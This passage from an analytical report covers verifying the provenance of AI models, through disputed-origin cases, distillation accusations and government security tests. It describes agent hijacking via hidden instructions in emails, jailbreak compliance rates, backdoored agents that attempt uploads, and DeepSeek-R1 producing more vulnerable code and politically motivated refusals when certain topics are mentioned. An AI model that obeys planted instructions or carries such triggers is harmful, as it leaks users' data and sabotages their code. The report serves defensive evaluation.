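Proofs of training are meant to make such statements checkable. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed that developers keep a log of intermediate versions of the weights and the data used between them. A verifier reruns some segments of the log and checks that each ends close to the next saved version. If 5% of the segments were false, rerunning 60 random ones would miss all the false ones about 5% of the time. Other researchers have since forged logs that pass the original checks. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*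 (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud added tests based on memorization, since a model should predict data unusually well just after training on it. These methods are still mostly research tools, and a developer that wants to keep its data secret has a reason not to hand over the log.

The team can't create any of these records itself. It can hash the files today, but the hash will identify them only if a trusted source recorded the same hash earlier. It can sign the files only in its own name. To write a convincing training log, it would need the data and the intermediate weights, which only the people who trained the model ever had. The anonymous uploader may not have them either, if they were reposting a copy they found.

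## Cases in which a model's origin was disputed or its training undisclosed

### Miqu-70B

One well-known anonymous upload turned out to be a leaked Mistral model. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports that a user named "Miqu Dev" posted miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face in late January 2024. The uploader did not say who made the model but noted that it used the same prompt format as Mistral's models. Users guessed that "miqu" was short for "Mistral quantized". Both clues were weak, because anyone can copy a prompt format or choose a suggestive name.

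A few days later, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wrote that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a quantized and watermarked copy of an old Mistral model. Mistral had made the model by retraining Llama 2. Mensch apparently left a comment that the uploader "might consider attribution" instead of demanding that the files be removed.

Zhu and colleagues later confirmed that Miqu descended from Llama 2. Their matching test gave Miqu and Llama-2-70B the lowest p-value that ordinary computer arithmetic can represent. Two other models of the same shape, Llama-3.1-70B and Palmyra-Fin-70B from the company Writer, had p-values of 0.57 and 0.54 against Llama 2. Someone who ran the test on the day of the upload would have learned that Miqu descended from Llama 2, as many hobbyists' fine-tunes do, but would still have needed Mensch's statement to know that Mistral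 made it.

### Llama3-V and Reflection 70B

At the end of May 2024, three developers, two of them Stanford students, released Llama3-V, a model that answers questions about images. They claimed that it rivaled OpenAI's GPT-4V and had cost less than $500 to train. Users soon noticed that, apart from some changed names, its code and configuration matched those of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a Chinese model from Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest.

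The MiniCPM team then found that Llama3-V could read the characters on ancient bamboo slips. MiniCPM had learned this skill from scans that its developers had labeled themselves and never published, so shared public data could not explain why both models had it. Two of Llama3-V's developers apologized in early June and withdrew the model. Bin Adil and Aamir describe Llama3-V as substantially copied.

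In September 2024, Matt Shumer, head of the startup HyperWrite, released Reflection 70B, which he described as a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained to detect and correct its own mistakes. He called it the best open model in the world. Outside testers couldn't reproduce its scores with the published weights. Users who subtracted the weights of Meta's models from the published ones concluded that the model was a fine-tune of the older Llama 3. A version that Shumer hosted online did better, but some users suspected it was forwarding their questions to Anthropic's Claude.

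Shumer apologized. Sahil Chaudhary, whose company had supplied the training data, later blamed a bug in the evaluation code for some of the scores and denied that the hosted version had used Claude. Anyone could download the files, so comparing weights settled the question about them, but outsiders could not inspect the hosted version. If the team first tested its anonymous model in an online demo, it should repeat the tests on the files, because the demo may have run something else.

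### Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B

On June 30, 2025, Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a model with 72 billion weights, and said it had trained the model from scratch on its own chips. MoE stands for "mixture of experts", a design in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel MLP blocks. Four days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B by "upcycling", which means copying an ordinary model's MLP layers to turn it into a mixture of experts and then continuing to train it.

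In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) based this on the standard deviation curves described earlier, comparing Pangu's curves with Qwen's for each of four attention matrices.

| Attention matrix | Correlation between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|
| Query | 0.867 |
| Key | 0.928 |
| Value | 0.939 |
| Output | 0.973 |
| Average | 0.927 |

The average means little without a baseline. Yoon and colleagues compared all 66 pairs of twelve models from several families and found that most correlations were between 0.3 and 0.7. They also found that Qwen1.5-MoE, which Alibaba had openly upcycled from a smaller model, had kept that model's pattern.

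Huawei's research division, Noah's Ark Lab, denied the claim the next day, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). Critics had also found the line "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group" in Huawei's published code. *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reports Huawei's reply that it follows open-source licenses and labels borrowed code as they require. The notice shows only that Huawei reused code, which a developer can do while training new weights. An anonymous employee also accused Huawei of using other companies' models to catch up with its rivals, according to Inside Telecom's *Huawei Asserts AI Models' Domestic Following Whistleblower*.

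Commenters in China objected, with good reason, that standard deviations are too little evidence. Each curve reduces each layer's matrix of millions of weights to one number. Suppose the standard deviations in four layers are 0.010, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.040 in one model and 0.021, 0.022, 0.023 and 0.025 in another. Their correlation is 0.98, though the only similarity is that both sets of values rise with depth. The background correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 also come mostly from models by different developers. Within the Qwen family, correlations ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, so a similar training method might bring two separately trained models close to 0.927. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, a fingerprint apparently based on the same curves gave high scores even to models of independent origin, which supports the objection.

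HonestAGI's analysis disappeared from GitHub, although The Decoder found an archived copy. Bin Adil and Aamir write that no neutral party could rerun the analysis during the dispute, and nobody has settled it since. Upcycling would have copied the attention matrices, so comparing them weight by weight would be better evidence than comparing their curves. Even then, a low similarity would not fully clear Huawei, because further training can also lower similarity. It cut Llemma's cosine similarity with Llama 2 to about one half, and Huawei reported training on far more data, 13 trillion tokens.

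### Products built on a model they do not name

In March 2026, Cursor, a maker of programming tools, released a coding model called Composer 2. Users spotted references to Kimi, the model family of the Chinese company Moonshot, and asked for an explanation. Cursor then confirmed that it had built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5. eWEEK's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) quotes a Cursor executive's estimate that only about a quarter of the total computing went into the base model and the rest went into Cursor's own training.

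Cursor later published its method, which was further pretraining on code followed by reinforcement learning on simulated programming work. Users had learned the model's ancestry, but *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists the added training data for the next version, Composer 2.5, as undisclosed. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and another House committee reported that American companies widely use Chinese open-weight models and that much of this use is hard to track. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's owner among the report's examples.

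The origin of Writer's Palmyra X5 is still unresolved. Writer sells it as its own model and has not named a base model. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) asked 94 models to answer 96 requests such as "Name a sound" with one word, and recorded how often each model gave each answer. Palmyra X5 and a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 235B were each other's closest match. On a typical question, Palmyra X5's answers were about ten times as probable under the Qwen3 model's answer frequencies as under those of the next candidate.

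Parikh warns that such a match doesn't prove descent. *DistDNA* (2026), which identifies models by a similar method, adds that the true source may not be among the candidates. Writer says its next model, Palmyra x6, is based on GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. This makes it more plausible that X5 was also built on another model, which Writer hasn't named, but doesn't show which one.

Parikh also spent $7.20 checking 96 services that offered 13 open models through the marketplace OpenRouter. The answers matched the advertised model in 92 cases. One service that advertised Meta's Llama 4 Maverick answered like Google's Gemma 4, and Maverick ranked 91st of the 94 possible matches. The model also called itself Gemma 4, and the service billed for the number of tokens that Gemma's tokenizer produces, which left little doubt that the model was Gemma 4. Of the other three services, one behaved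 like the advertised model with its reasoning switched off, and Parikh could not resolve the remaining two.

### Accusations of distillation

In September 2026, the FBI and two US security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese companies of distilling American models (Moon, 2026, *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*). China's commerce ministry had already said in July that many American companies distill Chinese models (CNA, 2026, *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*). Since distillation may leave no trace in the weights, outsiders have looked at the style of the models' outputs instead.

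*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) tested whether three leading models could name the maker of a text. The best, Claude Fable 5.2, recognized most texts from Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 but attributed the newest Kimi's texts to other companies' models. The paper concludes that new Kimi and Qwen releases read like Claude or GPT. This is consistent with the US agencies' statement that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Claude's output.

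Anthropic accuses Alibaba of distilling Claude into Qwen3.5 through 3.7, yet Fable 5.2 correctly named Alibaba for at least 80% of the texts from each of the three releases before Qwen3.8. All three judges attributed most of Qwen3.8's texts to GPT. If Anthropic is right, a model can learn from Claude and still write recognizably like its own model family, so a distinctive style doesn't rule out distillation.

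DeepSeek and Moonshot face a suspicion like the one about Reflection's hosted version. In September, China's internet regulator was investigating whether the two companies had passed users' prompts to Claude, according to *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot AI Over Anthropic's Claims* (Dellinger, 2026). If they had, some answers from their services would not have come from the weights they publish.

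### What settled the disputes

| Case | First clue | What settled it |
|---|---|---|
| Miqu-70B | Name and prompt format | Mistral's admission, later backed by a test of the weights |
| Llama3-V | Matching code | A skill learned from unpublished data, then an apology |
| Reflection 70B | Scores that nobody could reproduce | Subtracting the weights, for the files only |
| Pangu Pro MoE | Similar curves | Still open |
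| Composer 2 | References to Kimi | Cursor's admission |
| Palmyra X5 | Similar one-word answers | Still open |
| "Llama 4 Maverick" service | Dissimilar one-word answers | The model's own name for itself and its token counts |

The two open cases rest mainly on similarity scores. A maker can attribute a correlation of 0.927 to similar training methods, but not a skill that only a rival's private data could teach. Exact evidence may also have prompted some of the admissions, since a company has little reason to confess while an innocent explanation is available. The team can't count on an anonymous uploader to confess, so it should check its own model for exact traces, such as leftover names in the configuration, before it spends time on similarity scores.

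None of these findings showed that a model was safe to use. Miqu would have had the same p-value against Llama 2 even if its uploader had added a backdoor, and Cursor's customers could not learn from its admission how Kimi K2.5 might respond to a trigger in its prompt.

### Government tests of DeepSeek and Kimi

The publishers of DeepSeek and Kimi are well known, but they haven't released their training data, so outsiders have to test the models' behavior. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates AI models for the US government, published its tests of DeepSeek in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's models lagged behind US models in performance, cost, security and adoption. CAISI compared them with three OpenAI models and one from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI standards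 institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).

One test measured agent hijacking, which CAISI describes as an attack through data that an agent reads, such as an email with hidden instructions. iHLS reports that agents using R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model, were on average 12 times as likely as agents using US models to carry out harmful instructions, such as stealing passwords in a simulation. Another test used jailbreaking prompts, which are designed to get around a model's safety training. DeepSeek's model complied with 94% of malicious requests and the US models with 8%, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*.

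The evaluators also asked 190 questions about Chinese history and politics. DeepSeek V3.1 repeated misleading government narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, as TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports.

The hijacking result matters most to a team that wants to connect a model to its email. An agent that follows instructions in strangers' messages can leak private data even if it has no backdoor, and a scanner for backdoor triggers would not flag this weakness.

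The numbers warrant caution for several reasons. A ratio of 12 could mean 6% against 0.5% or 60% against 5%, which are very different risks. CAISI compared models of similar performance rather than similar size. With 190 questions, 5% is only about ten answers. CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department and wrote the report under a White House plan requiring evaluations of foreign AI, so it had a political reason to look for faults. But DeepSeek's weights are public, so anyone who distrusts the evaluators can repeat the tests.

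CAISI evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 on programming, science, mathematics and hacking tasks. It also compared how closely the answers of Kimi, GPT-5 and other models followed the Chinese Communist Party's positions.

In July 2026, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3's hacking skills before Moonshot published the weights. It scored 32.2% on the ExploitBench benchmark, while leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to ThreatCluster's *Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*. It could not make the target computer run a program of the attacker's choosing in any of the 41 tasks, while US models did so in 20. With 41 failures, the true success rate on similar tasks could still be as high as 7%. Callahan's *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops 'Without Pushback'* reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, and adds that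 people who run the weights themselves also lack the filters of Moonshot's service.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that the low score supports the accusation of distillation. This inference is weak because a model could also score badly if its developers trained it on few hacking tasks, and the score gives no indication of which model was its teacher.

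### Political words and insecure code

In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported behavior in DeepSeek-R1 that looked more like a backdoor. Its researchers combined 50 programming tasks with 121 variations of the context, many of which mentioned subjects that are politically sensitive in China. They ran each prompt five times, for 30,250 replies. Serious vulnerabilities appeared in 19% of R1's programs without added context, and in 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet.

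R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, in 45% of cases. Sometimes it planned a complete solution in its reasoning before refusing.

The rise for Tibet, from 19% to 27.2%, may be due to chance. CrowdStrike ran 50 tasks five times each, giving 250 replies per variation. If the replies are independent, the difference has a p-value of about 0.03. But CrowdStrike tried 120 variations, and about two of them would show a rise that large by chance even if none had any effect. After correcting for 120 comparisons, the researchers would need about 1,000 replies per variation to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

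### Intent, side effect or neither

If the effect is real, DeepSeek might have planted it. But it would be ineffective sabotage, because mentioning Tibet produced only about one extra vulnerable program in every twelve, whereas the backdoored SilentCall agents attempted their upload almost every time. The small effect makes intent less likely but doesn't rule it out, since a saboteur might accept a low rate because it is easier to deny.

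CrowdStrike considered it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 to write insecure code, and thought a side effect of its training more plausible. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training a model to treat certain subjects as undesirable might also worsen its work on those subjects. Other researchers have found that fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior can make it behave badly elsewhere. Such a side effect would be close to a natural trojan, a trigger that arises in training without anyone planting it.

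The refusals are some evidence that DeepSeek intended the censorship, but not that it intended the flawed code. A model that plans a solution and then declines to give it has probably learned a rule about the subject, and DeepSeek had a legal reason to teach one. The political answers in CAISI's test are harder to classify. V3.1 repeated government narratives more often in Chinese than in English, which could result from deliberate training or from the Chinese text it learned from.

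Neither explanation may be needed, since an unusual detail in a prompt might distract a model whatever the subject. An examiner could check this by replacing Tibet with an equally odd but harmless detail, and could also run the same prompts on the base model from before chat training. If the gap appears only after chat training, something in that training caused it. Finding out why would require the training examples or an explanation from the people who chose them, and DeepSeek has published neither.

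The team can protect itself without settling the question of intent. It can give the model the same programming tasks with and without the names of the team's customers, countries and projects, run a vulnerability checker on the results, and reject the model if the code has more vulnerabilities when the names are included.
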